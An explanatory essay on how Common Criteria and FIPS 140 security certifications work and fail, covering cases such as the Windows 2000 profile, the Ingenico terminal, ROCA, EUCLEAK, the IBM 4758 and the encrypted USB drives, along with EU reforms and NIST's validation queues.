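Makers and laboratories also measure the time differently. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a study of NIAP by the US Congress's auditors, explains that makers count from the day they decide to seek a certificate, while laboratories count from the day they sign the contract until they finish testing. Preparing the documents takes about six months on average before testing can start. In FCW's *GAO*, a news report on that study, a Cisco director says that 10 to 18 months is common, while the head of a laboratory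 says testing can take as little as two to four weeks. Both figures may be right for the part of the process each speaker sees.

### Windows 2000 and its well-behaved users

Shapiro's main complaint about the Windows certificate concerned the profile. It was meant for an "assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community" and to protect against accidental or casual attempts to break in. According to the profile itself, it didn't suit systems that face determined attacks by hostile and well-funded people. In Shapiro's blunt paraphrase, buyers shouldn't connect the computer to the Internet, use email on it or install software from anyone they didn't trust completely.

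NIAP's report assumes somewhat less trustworthy users, who may try to get around the security controls. But it also assumes that every user has permission to see information of that sensitivity, that the computers are in a controlled building, that the communication lines are protected and that one management runs the whole network. This is close to the closed system that the Ware Report had considered manageable 32 years earlier. The evaluation therefore covered snooping by authorized users but not remote attacks by skilled criminals.

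Shapiro went too far when he also argued that an EAL4 evaluation needn't examine the software at all. *Windows 2000 declared secure* (jim, 2002), a mailing-list post from the time, quotes a description of EAL4 that includes analysis of part of the implementation and an independent search for vulnerabilities. SAIC had also run Microsoft's tests, and some of its own, on installed copies of Windows.

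His point about the profile still holds despite this. In fairness to Microsoft, he called the profile the most complete then available for operating systems and thought Linux was no better. He had his own interest in the matter because he was building a research operating system that he expected to reach EAL7.

Microsoft advertised the certificate as covering "the broadest set of real-world scenarios yet achieved by any operating system", but its announcement left out the assumptions. Although anyone could look them up, a buyer who saw only "EAL4" learned how thoroughly SAIC had examined the product, not which attackers it had considered.

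The kind of installation certification Ware proposed would have exposed the mismatch, because an inspector would have visited the office and found the Internet connection. Murdoch and colleagues point out that the Orange Book and the Common Criteria both cover only the design stage. US agencies with national security systems had a separate procedure for approving the whole system, as GAO describes. An ordinary company that bought Windows had to do this itself, and probably didn't.

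Recertification was also a problem, because installing a security patch left the owner with a version that nobody had evaluated. NIAP let makers submit only the changes for review, but 10 of the 18 agencies that told GAO they had bought evaluated products complained that the list of evaluated products didn't include the latest versions.

Makers can also narrow the scope of an evaluation. Anderson and Fuloria report in *Certification and Evaluation* that an evaluation of the earlier Windows NT covered workstations without disks, a configuration few people would want. According to GAO, if a security feature turned out to be flawed, the maker could remove it from the evaluation instead of fixing it. The certificate would then be accurate even though the product sold to customers still had the flaw.

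### A card terminal that nobody certified

The Ingenico i3300 was a terminal where shoppers entered their bank card PINs. The relevant Protection Profile addressed the realistic threat that a criminal would hide a device inside the terminal to record PINs. It required the terminal to detect such a device with high probability or otherwise defeat it. Anderson and Fuloria add that tampering with one terminal was supposed to cost at least $25,000.

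Murdoch and colleagues found that a criminal could cut a small hole in the terminal's case and hook a paperclip onto a line carrying unencrypted card details and PINs. A compartment at the back had room for the recording device. Criminals were already using similar attacks on this terminal before the researchers published theirs.

The i3300 terminal was sold as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. The researchers asked which laboratory had evaluated it but couldn't find out, and they couldn't get the report. In a proper Common Criteria evaluation, both the laboratory's name and the report are public. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal, but no government certification body had taken part. APACS, the British banks' trade association, ran the arrangement and called its approved terminals "Common Criteria evaluated" rather than "certified".

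Few shopkeepers would notice the difference between "evaluated" and "certified". GCHQ, the British intelligence agency then responsible for the scheme, replied that the matter wasn't its concern because nobody had registered the evaluation with it or claimed certification. Bluetooth's owners, by contrast, get customs officers to seize products that use the Bluetooth name without permission.

Windows met a requirement that was too modest for most of its buyers, while the i3300 terminal did not meet a requirement that was about right. The i3300 case shows that a licensed laboratory could pass a product with an easily found flaw and remain anonymous. It doesn't prove that government review would have worked, since nobody tried it.

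Secrecy also hurt bank customers, who had not chosen the terminal. When customers disputed a withdrawal, banks cited certification as evidence that the customer must have been careless or dishonest, often without disclosing the report. Without the report, the customer's expert could not check what the laboratory had tested.

### The case against letting makers choose

A maker wants a certificate quickly and cheaply, so it has reason to prefer a laboratory that asks few questions. Murdoch and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme's designers foresaw this and gave governments the power to revoke a laboratory's licence. But they knew of no government that had used this power, and laboratories with high standards complained to them of losing business.

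The threat of revoking a laboratory's licence is weak if it is never carried out. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a laboratory charges $300,000 per evaluation and would lose two clients a year by being strict, or $600,000 in fees. If losing its licence would cost it $5 million, leniency is more profitable unless it raises the yearly chance of revocation by more than 12 percentage points (0.6 ÷ 5 = 0.12). A laboratory that has never heard of a revocation will probably put the chance far lower.

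Shapiro told Route Fifty in 2007 that makers were already "walking down the street to a second evaluator" when the first wouldn't give them what they wanted, though he named no companies. Anderson says Germany's evaluations are extremely demanding and cost perhaps three times as much as Hungary's, while Hungary and Spain let laboratories go easy on their clients. Officials can't criticize another country's leniency publicly without offending its government, so nobody corrects it.

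Governments have their own reasons to protect a lenient laboratory. In the late 1990s Britain and Germany objected that French proposals for digital tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers spend at the wheel, were insecure. According to Anderson and Fuloria, the French then wrote a Protection Profile that suited their industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. Britain accepted the result, since rejecting it would have cast doubt on its own system for licensing laboratories.

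Much of this evidence is testimony rather than data, and three of these critiques aren't independent of one another because Ross Anderson wrote or co-wrote them. The absence of known revocations could also mean that the laboratories were all competent, though the i3300 and the certified chips that researchers later broke make that harder to believe.

Murdoch and colleagues suggest that where people other than the owner must rely on a certificate, as bank customers do, makers perhaps shouldn't be entirely free to choose the laboratory and the type and level of certification. They don't propose a return to the Orange Book, and they accept that there were good economic reasons for using commercial laboratories.

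### What the scheme offers in its defence

The maker pays the laboratory, but the laboratory doesn't issue the certificate. In the Windows case, NIAP's reviewers followed the evaluation as it happened, a closer check than Bluetooth's staff make when they approve a submission within a day. NIST also reviewed each American laboratory every year, and accreditation involved a site visit and a test of the staff's proficiency. Certification bodies publish a report on each product, including its assumptions and exact configuration. Shapiro's criticism of the Windows certificate was precise because he could read what it covered.

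NIAP officials told GAO that evaluators found software flaws in nearly all products and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. Officials at six of the seven makers GAO visited said that evaluation had improved how they developed products. Commercial laboratories also greatly increased the number of evaluated products on NIAP's list, from about 20 in January 2002 to 127 in February 2006.

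GAO found that NIAP had never measured whether the process worked. Confidentiality agreements between makers and laboratories made it hard to collect figures on flaws and fixes. According to FCW, a Defense Department official replied that NIAP had been collecting such figures since 2004. Even a full count of fixes wouldn't show how many flaws the evaluators had missed, or whether the makers would have found the fixed flaws themselves for less money.

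Government review also depends on having enough reviewers, because a reviewer with too many files has to trust the laboratory more. NIAP lost about ten reviewers in the 2005 financial year, and new reviewers needed 12 to 24 months of training. Five to seven more products entered evaluation each month.

Outsiders can't repeat an evaluation from the published reports, either. Part of SAIC's technical report on Windows was confidential, as was Microsoft's source code. Shapiro thought the basic scheme was sound but wanted all the evidence made public so that customers could confirm a result themselves. Most makers of proprietary software would refuse to publish that evidence.

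### Shared profiles and the 2014 limit

If each maker writes its own Security Target, two firewalls certified at EAL4 may have been evaluated against requirements with little in common. The United States responded by certifying only products that conform to an approved Protection Profile. Newer profiles also specify how the evaluator must check each requirement, which leaves a lenient laboratory less room to skip checks.

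The member countries applied the same idea to mutual recognition, their agreement to accept each other's certificates. They previously recognised certificates up to EAL4. Since the 2014 revision, they fully recognise a higher-level certificate only if it is based on a "collaborative" Protection Profile, which makers, laboratories, governments and academics write together. Sun and colleagues explain that without one, other members generally treat a certificate at EAL3 or above as EAL2. A smart card certified at EAL6 in France might therefore count as EAL2 in Japan, despite the extra evaluation it received.

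Profiles made it easier for buyers to compare products. Two routers that conform to the same profile have met the same requirements, and neither maker could leave out an awkward one. Evaluation against a profile also tends to cost less, because the maker has fewer documents to write. The US keeps products on its list for two years, compared with five in most other countries, so its list is more up to date.

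The change made evaluations shallower. Governments stopped recognising most of each other's evaluation work beyond EAL2, so a maker that sells worldwide has less reason to pay for closer examination of its design and code. A fixed list of checks probably also discourages evaluators from investigating suspicions outside it. Deep evaluation continues mainly in specialised markets. By Anderson's count, 85 of 1,472 certified products were at EAL6 or above in 2020, and French and German companies still offered many smart cards at high levels.

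Shared profiles also move the argument about scope to an earlier stage, when the profile is written, and makers have plenty of influence there. Anderson considers the scheme outside Europe "completely captured by vendor interests". His example is the certified fax machine, which doesn't encrypt faxes and only does what a fax machine should. He also accuses smart-card companies of pressing for requirements, such as development on computers cut off from the Internet, mainly to raise their rivals' costs. A profile can thus be too weak for buyers or too strict for competitors, and either mistake affects every product certified against it.

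A different problem for new kinds of product is that nobody has written a profile for them. At the end of 2021 there was no current profile for intrusion detection systems, and the nine certified products in that category had all been evaluated without one. Sun and colleagues list AI systems among the categories that the Common Criteria might cover in future. Until a suitable profile exists, a maker has to define its own scope, if the certification body allows that.

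## Common Criteria: certified products that were later broken

Security chips in passports and identity cards get a stricter evaluation than Windows 2000, whose certificate assumed well-behaved users, or the Ingenico terminal, which no government body reviewed. Evaluators of these chips assume a skilled attacker who has the card in hand, and a government body checks their work. Yet researchers have twice found serious flaws in software that Infineon, one of the largest makers of such chips, supplied with them.

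### ROCA: keys with a pattern

Estonians can use their identity cards to vote online. The cards affected in 2017 used RSA, a method based on two large secret prime numbers. The product of the two primes is public, and anyone can use it to check a signature. Forging a signature requires the primes themselves, and no one knows a practical way to find them if the card generated them well.

Infineon's library chose them badly. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, showed that every prime p from the library fitted one formula:

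p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

Here M is a known number, the product of the smallest primes (2 × 3 × 5 × 7 and so on), and "mod M" means the remainder after division by M. Only k and a vary between keys of the same size.

Suppose M were 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. A large random prime can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by 210, but powers of 65537 leave only 12 of them. An attacker could therefore ignore three-quarters of all primes. The real M is a product of at least 39 primes, and for a 512-bit key it cuts the number of possible values for each prime from about 2^256 to 2^99.

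That is still far too many to try one by one. But a method by the mathematician Don Coppersmith can calculate the rest of a prime from about half of its binary digits, and the correct value of a supplies enough of them. The researchers also found smaller substitutes for M that left far fewer values of a to try. An attacker would need only the public key, not the card. At worst, one processor core would take less than three months to break a 1024-bit key and 100 years to break a 2048-bit key, the most common size at the time. The average is half that, and attackers can divide the work, so 1,000 cores would break a typical 2048-bit key in about 18 days.

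The researchers, most of them at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, never saw Infineon's code. They generated large numbers of keys on the cards, noticed odd statistics in them, and worked out the formula from those. They could then recognise an affected public key in microseconds, with no false alarms in a million tests.

The evaluators missed the flaw, which a laboratory could have found by generating many keys and looking at the remainders. Presumably none did. Testing the chip's random number generator wouldn't have helped, because the generator worked properly. Nemec and colleagues report that even for certification, Infineon supplied the library only in compiled form, without source code. That would have hidden the formula from anyone reading the documents, but the researchers found the flaw with even less to work with.

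Nemec and colleagues estimated that the flaw, known as ROCA, was in at least tens of millions of devices. It also affected laptops and devices for signing software. By the time CRoCS, the Masaryk laboratory, published its *Public disclosure*, Microsoft, Google and several computer makers had released updates.

*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), another study from Masaryk, traces how Estonia learned of the problem. In June 2017, EU governments received a memo that named two vulnerable products and the company that had assembled them, but not Infineon. Estonia's card used a different certified chip with the same library, so the memo didn't identify it as vulnerable. The Estonian government found out only in early September, shortly before municipal elections. By mid-November, state officials had seen no evidence of identity theft, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017).

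It is harder to establish what happened to the certificates, because certification bodies don't normally publish a reason when they archive one. At least one affected chip model, the M7892 B11, stayed in the certification system, and the German certification body, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), certified it five times between 2012 and 2020.

### EUCLEAK: a calculation that took a telling amount of time

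A YubiKey is a small device that people plug into a computer to prove their identity when logging in to a website. It signs messages with a method called ECDSA. For each signature, the chip picks a secret random number, the nonce, and uses it once. Anyone who learns one nonce can calculate the private key for that account and make a working copy of the device.

Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, described how to get the nonce from an Infineon chip. While signing, the chip has to find the nonce's inverse, the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by the nonce and divided by a fixed number N. Infineon used the extended Euclidean algorithm, which divides one number by another, then divides again using the remainder, until nothing is left. If N is 31, a nonce of 7 takes three divisions:

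- 31 = 4 × 7 + 3
- 7 = 2 × 3 + 1
- 3 = 3 × 1 + 0

A nonce of 12 takes five divisions, so the time depends on the secret nonce. Someone who knew the results of the three divisions for 7 (4, 2 and 3) could work backwards to 7. On Infineon's chips, the time each division took revealed roughly how large its result was, and Roche found a way to reconstruct the nonce from this information.

Infineon had anticipated attacks of this kind and made the chip multiply the nonce by a random 32-bit number first. But a 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so an attacker who recovers the product can try them all.

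The attacker also needs the device itself. Roche had to open the case, hold a probe near the chip for a few minutes to record its electromagnetic signals, and then run calculations for about a day. He estimates that the basic equipment costs about €10,000. He used a more expensive oscilloscope for the YubiKey, but doubts it was necessary.

Roche, of the small French company NinjaLab, noticed the uneven timing around the start of 2022. His first attack failed in 2023, and he gave up that summer. He tried again in early 2024, and in March he succeeded on a programmable smart card made by Feitian, on which he could set the secret keys himself. Two weeks later the attack worked on the YubiKey. The security company NCC Group later accepted a request to reproduce the attack. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) calls this work "particularly crafty".

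By Roche's count, the flaw went unnoticed through about 80 evaluations over 14 years. His chart lists 77 certificates and 27 smaller updates for 19 chip models. The evaluations weren't all independent, because many were renewals for the same model, and Janovsky and colleagues note that the same laboratory usually does a product's later evaluations. A laboratory that had accepted this calculation in 2010 had little reason to attack it again in 2015.

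Evaluators may also have thought the algorithm was safe. Roche knew of no earlier attack of this kind on it, and he quotes a 2020 paper that still described it as safe, though researchers had attacked a closely related algorithm. Lack of access probably doesn't explain the failure, since Roche says laboratories can see the source code during an evaluation.

Roche demonstrated the full attack on the YubiKey and the Feitian card, and found signs of the same weakness in two newer Infineon products. He suspects every Infineon security chip running the company's own library is vulnerable, which could affect some passports, cars and cryptocurrency wallets. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied this. Many large card makers write their own libraries, so a card with an Infineon chip isn't necessarily vulnerable. The BSI said the German identity card was safe, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*.

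Infineon had a working fix by July 2024. It makes the random multiplier much longer, so an attacker can't try every value. But most of these chips can't receive a new library after sale, and owners can't update a YubiKey. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, switched to its own library for new devices.

The BSI issued new certificates for three products with updated software and told heise online that it was still analysing others. The slides for Roche's talk *EUCLEAK* (2025) show twelve new certificates, including those three, and label the other nine "Vulnerable ECC Library". One certificate can cover several versions of a library, so some of the nine may also include a safe version. A buyer would have to read the details to find out which version a product used.

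### Matching certificates to known flaws

The sec-certs project tried to measure how often certified products turn out to have flaws across the whole Common Criteria system, which famous cases like ROCA and EUCLEAK can't show. Janovsky and colleagues collected documents for 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates and checked the products against the National Vulnerability Database, a public US catalogue of flaws in hardware and software.

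The catalogue identifies affected products by maker, name and version. The team's program required the same maker and a compatible version, then measured how similar the names were. Two researchers checked a sample of 100 certificates for which the program had found a match, and 89% of the matches were right.

The team found at least one known flaw for 88 active certificates (about 5%) and 274 archived ones (about 7%). Of these flaws, 59% became public after the product was certified and 41% before. Makers may have fixed some of the earlier flaws in the certified version, but the documents often don't make this clear. The most common kinds of flaw, such as failing to check input properly, were much the same as in open-source software.

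Products' assurance levels had almost no relationship with how many flaws they had. The team measured this with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 (products at higher levels always have fewer flaws) through 0 (no relationship) to 1. The correlation was −0.02 for the number of flaws, which could easily be chance. It was −0.28 for average severity, so flaws in products at higher levels tended to be less serious. Some individual requirements, such as broader test coverage, had slightly stronger links with severity.

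These figures don't show that deeper evaluation prevented the serious flaws. Products at higher levels are often smaller and simpler, which could explain the difference. The study also had no comparable group of uncertified products.

The low percentages are not reassuring either, because the program found a catalogue entry for only 684 certificates, about 13% of the total. The rest may have no known flaw only because nobody had listed the product under a recognisable name. Roughly half of the 684 had a known flaw, but that sample is biased too, since products often enter such a catalogue because someone has reported a flaw in them.

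Scrutiny also varies a lot between products. Thousands of people can download an operating system and look for mistakes, but few have the equipment to attack a smart card, and card makers rarely report flaws to the catalogue. The team found only two smart-card flaws there, ROCA and one other, so it left smart cards out of most of the analysis, although they account for about a third of all certificates.

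The matching also ignores what each evaluation covered. One network camera was certified on the assumption that attackers couldn't connect to its local network. A flaw in the camera's network software would count in the study even though the evaluation had probably never covered it. Janovsky and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that buyers would expect the certificate to cover the whole camera.

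### One chip under many certificates

A passport maker typically buys a certified chip, adds software and has the combination certified. The laboratory relies on the chip's certificate instead of evaluating the chip again, and checks that the passport maker has used the chip as instructed. This "composite" evaluation saves a lot of money, but a flaw in the chip can affect every product built on it.

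*Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) mapped the links between certified products by searching the documents of 5,394 of them for each other's certificate numbers. About 62% of smart cards shared parts or evaluation results with another certified product, compared with less than 3% of products unrelated to smart cards. About a dozen chips supported more than 10% of all certified products. The chip with the most dependents (77) contained the ROCA library.

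A flaw in one product doesn't always affect the products linked to it, because they may not use the faulty part. In 15 groups of linked products the team examined by hand, 69% of the links leading to the most widely used product meant that the newer product used the whole of the older one. The team left out the largest group because its 707 products were too many to check.

Mistakes can also arise when certified parts are combined. One vulnerable smart card used a certified library that offered both "secure" and "fast" versions of the same functions, and the fast ones had no protection against attackers who measure the chip. The library's documentation described this difference correctly, but the researchers who broke the card thought its developers had probably used the fast versions by mistake.

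Some national bodies require makers to have the oldest certificate in such a chain re-evaluated every 18 months. Only 1% of Dutch-certified products broke this rule, while 23% of German-certified ones relied on a certificate older than 18 months. The Masaryk team couldn't explain the difference and warns that some re-evaluations may not be public. Eight certificates for versions of one German product, the KoCoBox, referred to a smart card whose certificate had been archived. The latest of the eight was issued nearly three years after the smart card's certificate was archived.

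Products built on another developer's AI model would inherit its flaws in a similar way, and someone would need to keep a record of which products depend on which model. For Common Criteria products, researchers had to reconstruct such a record from thousands of PDF files.

### When a patch ends the certified state

A security patch can take a product out of its certified state, as with Windows 2000. A customer whose contract requires certified products may then have to choose between the flawed certified version and the patched uncertified one.

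The Common Criteria covers changes to certified products through a process called "assurance continuity". The maker describes its changes in an impact analysis. If the certification body accepts that they are minor, it publishes a short maintenance report and extends the certificate to the new version. A major change requires a re-evaluation, although the laboratory can reuse earlier work. The impact analysis stays confidential, so outsiders can't check whether a change was minor.

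For *sec-certs*, Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance reports for products with flaws that had become public since certification. One report described new instructions for keeping a vulnerable feature switched off, which suggests that the flaw was still there. Another covered fixes for three flaws that were already public when the product was first certified three years earlier. Several argued that a flaw was outside the evaluated part of the product but left the reasons to the confidential analysis.

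Most certificates expire after five years and move to an archive. Archiving doesn't mean anyone has found a fault. People keep using the products, and other certified products often rely on them for more than a year afterwards. Early withdrawal seems to have little to do with publicly known flaws. Of 43 certificates that lasted less than a year, only two were for products with a flaw in the catalogue.

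### EUCC: new duties after certification

The European Union has been merging its members' separate schemes into one, EUCC, which came into use in 2025. EUCC keeps the Common Criteria's methods and commercial laboratories. Its rules, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), forbid self-declaration and normally limit certificates to five years. The main additions concern what happens after certification.

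The maker must watch for reports of flaws in its product and in the components it depends on, and analyse each one. The regulation sets no fixed deadline for this, only a time "appropriate" to how serious and how exploitable the flaw is. If the flaw probably breaks the certificate's promises, the maker must report it to the certification body. Then there are three possibilities:

- If the maker can fix the flaw, it proposes a remedy and the certification body reviews the certificate.
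- If the flaw can't be fixed, the certification body must withdraw the certificate.
- If only a stronger attacker than the certificate assumes could exploit the flaw, the certificate can stand, but the maker must keep watching.

The maker must also warn companies whose certificates depend on its own. Had this rule applied in 2017, Infineon would have had to warn card makers with such certificates, but not the governments that issued the cards to citizens. EUCLEAK would be harder to classify, because Infineon could fix the library for new chips but not for most of those already sold. The regulation doesn't make clear whether such a flaw counts as fixable.

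For other breaches, the maker has at most 30 days to propose a remedy. The certification body can suspend a certificate for up to 42 days, and the national authority can extend this to a year in total. A suspended certificate remains legally valid, but the maker must stop advertising it and tell buyers why it was suspended. If the certification body narrows a certificate's scope, it must withdraw the old certificate and issue a new one. This should make it harder for makers to quietly remove a flawed feature from the evaluation, as the Masaryk researchers had seen some do.

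National authorities must also check at least 4% of certificates each year. At that minimum rate, random selection would give a five-year certificate about an 18% chance of being checked (1 − 0.96^5). Authorities select by risk instead, which should work better. But the body that issued the certificate does the review, with help from the original laboratory, so the reviewers are the people most likely to miss what the first evaluation missed.

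Patching remains awkward because products sold as certified must be "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory evaluated. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), an amendment that took effect at the end of December 2025, lists repairing an exploitable flaw as an example of a major change, which should require re-evaluation. Makers can partly ease this problem by planning ahead, since a certificate can include an assessed process for applying patches, according to the text of the rules on Lexaris.

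The amendment also requires the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to publish each product's Security Target in English as well as the original language, so buyers in 2026 should find it easier to see what an evaluation covered. If an unchanged product fails a certification body's reassessment against newer threats, the body must now withdraw the certificate, though it can issue another with a different scope. The move to the new rules was still under way in 2026, and some chip certifications could rely on interim guidance if they began before 1 October. Little is public so far about how the scheme works in practice, such as how many certificates authorities have suspended or what their yearly checks found.

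### Failure or a higher bar?

ROCA looks like a plain failure. The flaw was in key generation, one of the most important things a security chip does. Evaluators missed it for years despite having the chips and much of the documentation, while outsiders found it by studying the keys. Exploiting it required no physical access or special equipment.

EUCLEAK reflects better on certification than the Ingenico case does. Criminals could defeat the Ingenico terminal with a paperclip, while Roche, an expert in this kind of attack, needed about two years, with long breaks, to develop his. He first attacked another part of the signature calculation and found no weakness there. The 32-bit masking was inadequate, but it made the attack harder. He still advises people to keep using affected YubiKeys, because stealing a password with a fake website is much easier than borrowing someone's key and opening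 it in a laboratory.

It is unclear how much of that difficulty certification caused. Infineon might have built most of the same defences anyway, because banks and governments would have asked for them. Figures on the flaws that makers fixed before sale would help, but GAO found that they are hard to get. The small number of known breaks is also weak evidence, because few people can do this work and the chips are hard to study.

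Evaluation most likely made familiar attacks harder but did much less against mistakes that nobody had thought to look for. More evaluations of the same kind would probably not have changed that. Outsiders discovered both flaws after finding a way to see more than an ordinary user could. The ROCA team could export large numbers of keys from cards, and Roche could buy a programmable card with a similar chip and library. If every product had been as closed as the YubiKey, both flaws might have gone undiscovered for longer.

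## FIPS 140: where the tested boundary ends

The ROCA and EUCLEAK flaws were in the part of the product that laboratories had examined. Attackers can also leave that part alone and exploit whatever surrounds it. Two clear cases involve FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data, signs messages and stores keys.

NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security jointly run the certification programme for these modules. As in the Common Criteria, the maker hires an accredited laboratory, and government reviewers decide whether to issue a certificate, called a "validation". According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, more than 1,000 modules have active certificates. US agencies that need to encrypt data must use a module with an active certificate. NIST treats data encrypted by any other module as unencrypted, so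 a maker without a certificate can hardly sell to the government.

### The maker draws the boundary

The maker declares which components fall within the module's boundary, and the laboratory tests only those. The module can be a sealed box, a single chip or a library of code inside a larger program. In *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* (2025), Jason Lawlor of the testing company Lightship Security advises makers to choose the "smallest usable boundary" and to look at what their competitors did, because they get no "brownie points" for a larger scope. A smaller boundary saves the maker time and money and makes the module easier to reuse in many products, but it leaves more of each product untested.

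The standard has four levels:

- Level 1 requires approved algorithms that work correctly, but no special physical protection.
- Level 2 adds seals or coatings that show whether someone has opened the module. Users must also prove that they hold a role, such as administrator.
- At Level 3, users must identify themselves individually, and the module must resist attempts to open it and reach the keys.
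- At Level 4, the module must detect physical attacks from any direction and erase its keys.

A high level doesn't cover components outside the boundary. Certificates warn about some of these gaps. For example, NIST's *Certificate #5247*, for a module used with the programming language Go, offers "no assurance of the minimum strength" of the keys the module generates. NIST's *Caveats* explains that such a module gets its random starting values from outside the boundary, where the programme hasn't evaluated them. If those values are predictable, an attacker can guess the keys even if the module does every calculation correctly. The module's next version has its own source of randomness with a separate certificate, according to *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026), a newsletter from Geomys, which maintains the module.

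### How two weak keys opened the IBM 4758

The IBM 4758 was a card that banks installed in computers to store the keys for their payment systems. It had a Level 4 certificate. Anyone who tried to cut into it had to get past several layers of tamper-detecting mesh, hard resin, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors.

The evaluation covered the hardware and core software. As Murdoch and colleagues explain, it didn't cover the Common Cryptographic Architecture, the IBM program that controlled what bank staff could do with the keys. This program was meant to prevent any employee acting alone from learning the most sensitive keys.

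The card used DES, an encryption method whose 56-bit keys were short enough by 2001 for an attacker to try them all. It also used a stronger version, triple-DES, with a 112-bit key made of two halves. Triple-DES encrypts with the left half, decrypts with the right and encrypts with the left again. If the halves are identical, the decryption cancels the first encryption, leaving ordinary DES. The card could therefore treat an old 56-bit key as a 112-bit key with two identical halves.

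IBM's program let staff export a 112-bit key only if the card first encrypted it with another 112-bit key. Mike Bond, one of Murdoch's co-authors, published a way around this rule in 2001:

1. The attacker asks the card to generate two 56-bit keys, A and B. In their longer form, these are A-A and B-B.
2. The attacker finds A and B by trying every possible key, which took two days in 2001.
3. The attacker joins the left half of A-A to the right half of B-B. The program doesn't check that the two halves belong together, so it accepts A-B as a strong 112-bit key.
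4. The attacker tells the card to export its other keys, encrypted with A-B, and then decrypts them.

Finding A and B takes at most 2 × 2^56, or 2^57, guesses. Guessing a 112-bit key directly could take 2^112 guesses, about 36 quadrillion times as many.

The attacker used only commands that the program allowed, so the sensors had nothing to detect. More thorough hardware testing wouldn't have helped. The certificate was accurate, but the laboratory hadn't evaluated the software that enforced the rule that mattered most to the banks.

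IBM may have learned from this. Its entries in NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) include a "4770-001 CCA Hardware Security Module", and CCA stands for the same banking program. The name suggests that the boundary now includes the program, although the list doesn't define the boundary.

### USB drives that accepted any password

In December 2009 the German security company SySS reported that it could unlock several models of encrypted USB drive without the password. The drives used AES, a strong encryption method that SySS didn't need to break.

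A drive's owner unlocked it by typing a password into a program on a computer. If the password was right, the program sent the drive a string of characters that told it to decrypt the data. According to Nextgov's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010), this string was always the same. SySS wrote a tool that made the program send it no matter what the user typed. Schneier's *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked* quotes a news report that one string worked for every drive of the same type.

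SanDisk and Verbatim had certificates for some of the affected models. Nextgov lists Kingston's drives as uncertified, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure* lists them as certified at Level 2. Kingston recalled its affected drives, while SanDisk and Verbatim offered software updates.

According to NIST's initial analysis, the fault lay in the software that authorised decryption, not in the module it had certified. NIST left the certificates in force while it considered whether to change its process. NIST's explanation may be correct, but the drive was also at fault because it decrypted the data for anyone who sent the fixed string. A laboratory could have found this by setting two different passwords and comparing the messages that reached the drive. A customer who bought a "FIPS Edition" drive would reasonably have assumed that the certificate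 covered password checking.

### Why a certified part isn't enough

The IBM card and the USB drives encrypted data correctly, but they accepted commands from software that an attacker could misuse. A product's security depends on every part that can issue such commands, so a certificate for one part doesn't cover the whole product. Murdoch and colleagues note that researchers can now reason about some combinations of parts, such as certain cryptographic protocols, but still have no general method for systems that mix trusted and untrusted parts. The Ware Report raised the same doubt in 1970.

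Certifying only part of a product still saves money, as it does with passport chips. A module's certificate also names any other certified module it depends on, which makes flaws easier to trace. NIST advises buyers to check whether a product is itself a certified module or merely contains one. If it merely contains one, somebody still has to examine the rest of the product. The same would be true if a company connected another company's tested AI model to its own tools and customer data.

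### A server that writes new tests

FIPS 140 certification includes a separate check that each cryptographic algorithm gives the right answers. Laboratories and the government used to email each other zip files of test questions, according to the documentation for BoringSSL, Google's cryptographic library. The Automated Cryptographic Validation Protocol (ACVP) replaced the emails with an exchange between the product and a government server. Fussell (2024), in *ACVP Protocol*, describes the steps:

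1. The product's software tells the server which algorithms and options the product supports, such as AES with 128-bit keys.
2. The server generates a set of inputs for those options.
3. The product calculates the answers and returns them.
4. The server checks each answer. If even one is wrong, the maker must fix the fault and submit answers for the whole set again.
5. Once the product has passed every set, the maker can apply for a certificate that records the product and the system on which it ran.

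A maker could store the answers to a fixed public test, but this test uses new questions. AES with a 128-bit key encrypts data in blocks of 128 bits, so there are 2^256 possible combinations of key and block, far too many for any product to store the answers. The only practical way to answer new questions is to do the calculation, so a maker who prepares for the test ends up with a product that encrypts correctly.

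The server offers sample sessions in which makers can practise and see the expected answers. Those answers are of little use later because an official session has different inputs. Lawlor says anyone can use the practice server, but only accredited organisations can use the official one.

All this depends on a specification that allows exactly one right answer. For a given key and block, AES has one correct output, and the server can calculate it. Graphics drivers and chatbots don't meet this condition because two different pictures or replies can both be acceptable.

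Even some cryptographic functions don't fit the method well. A new key generated by a module should be unpredictable, even to the server. The server can check that the key has the right mathematical form, but a key can have that form and still be weak. The weak ROCA keys, for example, were made of genuine primes. NIST therefore has a separate programme for sources of randomness, in which laboratories examine each source's design and run statistical tests on samples of its output.

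Random inputs can also miss rare faults. If a bug affects one input in a billion, a test with 1,000 random inputs has only about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it, so the server's designers need to add inputs that are likely to trigger faults. The server can't verify which software produced the answers, so a dishonest maker could forward the questions to another company's software and return its answers. Someone trustworthy has to watch the test, which is one reason to restrict the official server to accredited organisations.

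### A year in the queue

The server can check an algorithm without human help, but people still have to review the rest of a laboratory's report. Lawlor estimated in October 2025 that the programme had about 15 staff. His timeline shows a module spending 13 to 15 months in the queue, compared with two to four months in testing.

The sec-certs project, whose researchers also matched Common Criteria certificates to known flaws, records the queue daily. Its records show how long the Go module, an Intel network module and an Amazon security module each waited before a reviewer started work.

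| Module | Joined the queue | Wait for review to start | Review finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, version 1.0.0 | May 2025 | At least 200 days | April 2026 |
| Intel network module | June 2025 | 250 days | May 2026 |
| Amazon security module | May 2025 | 329 days | June 2026 |
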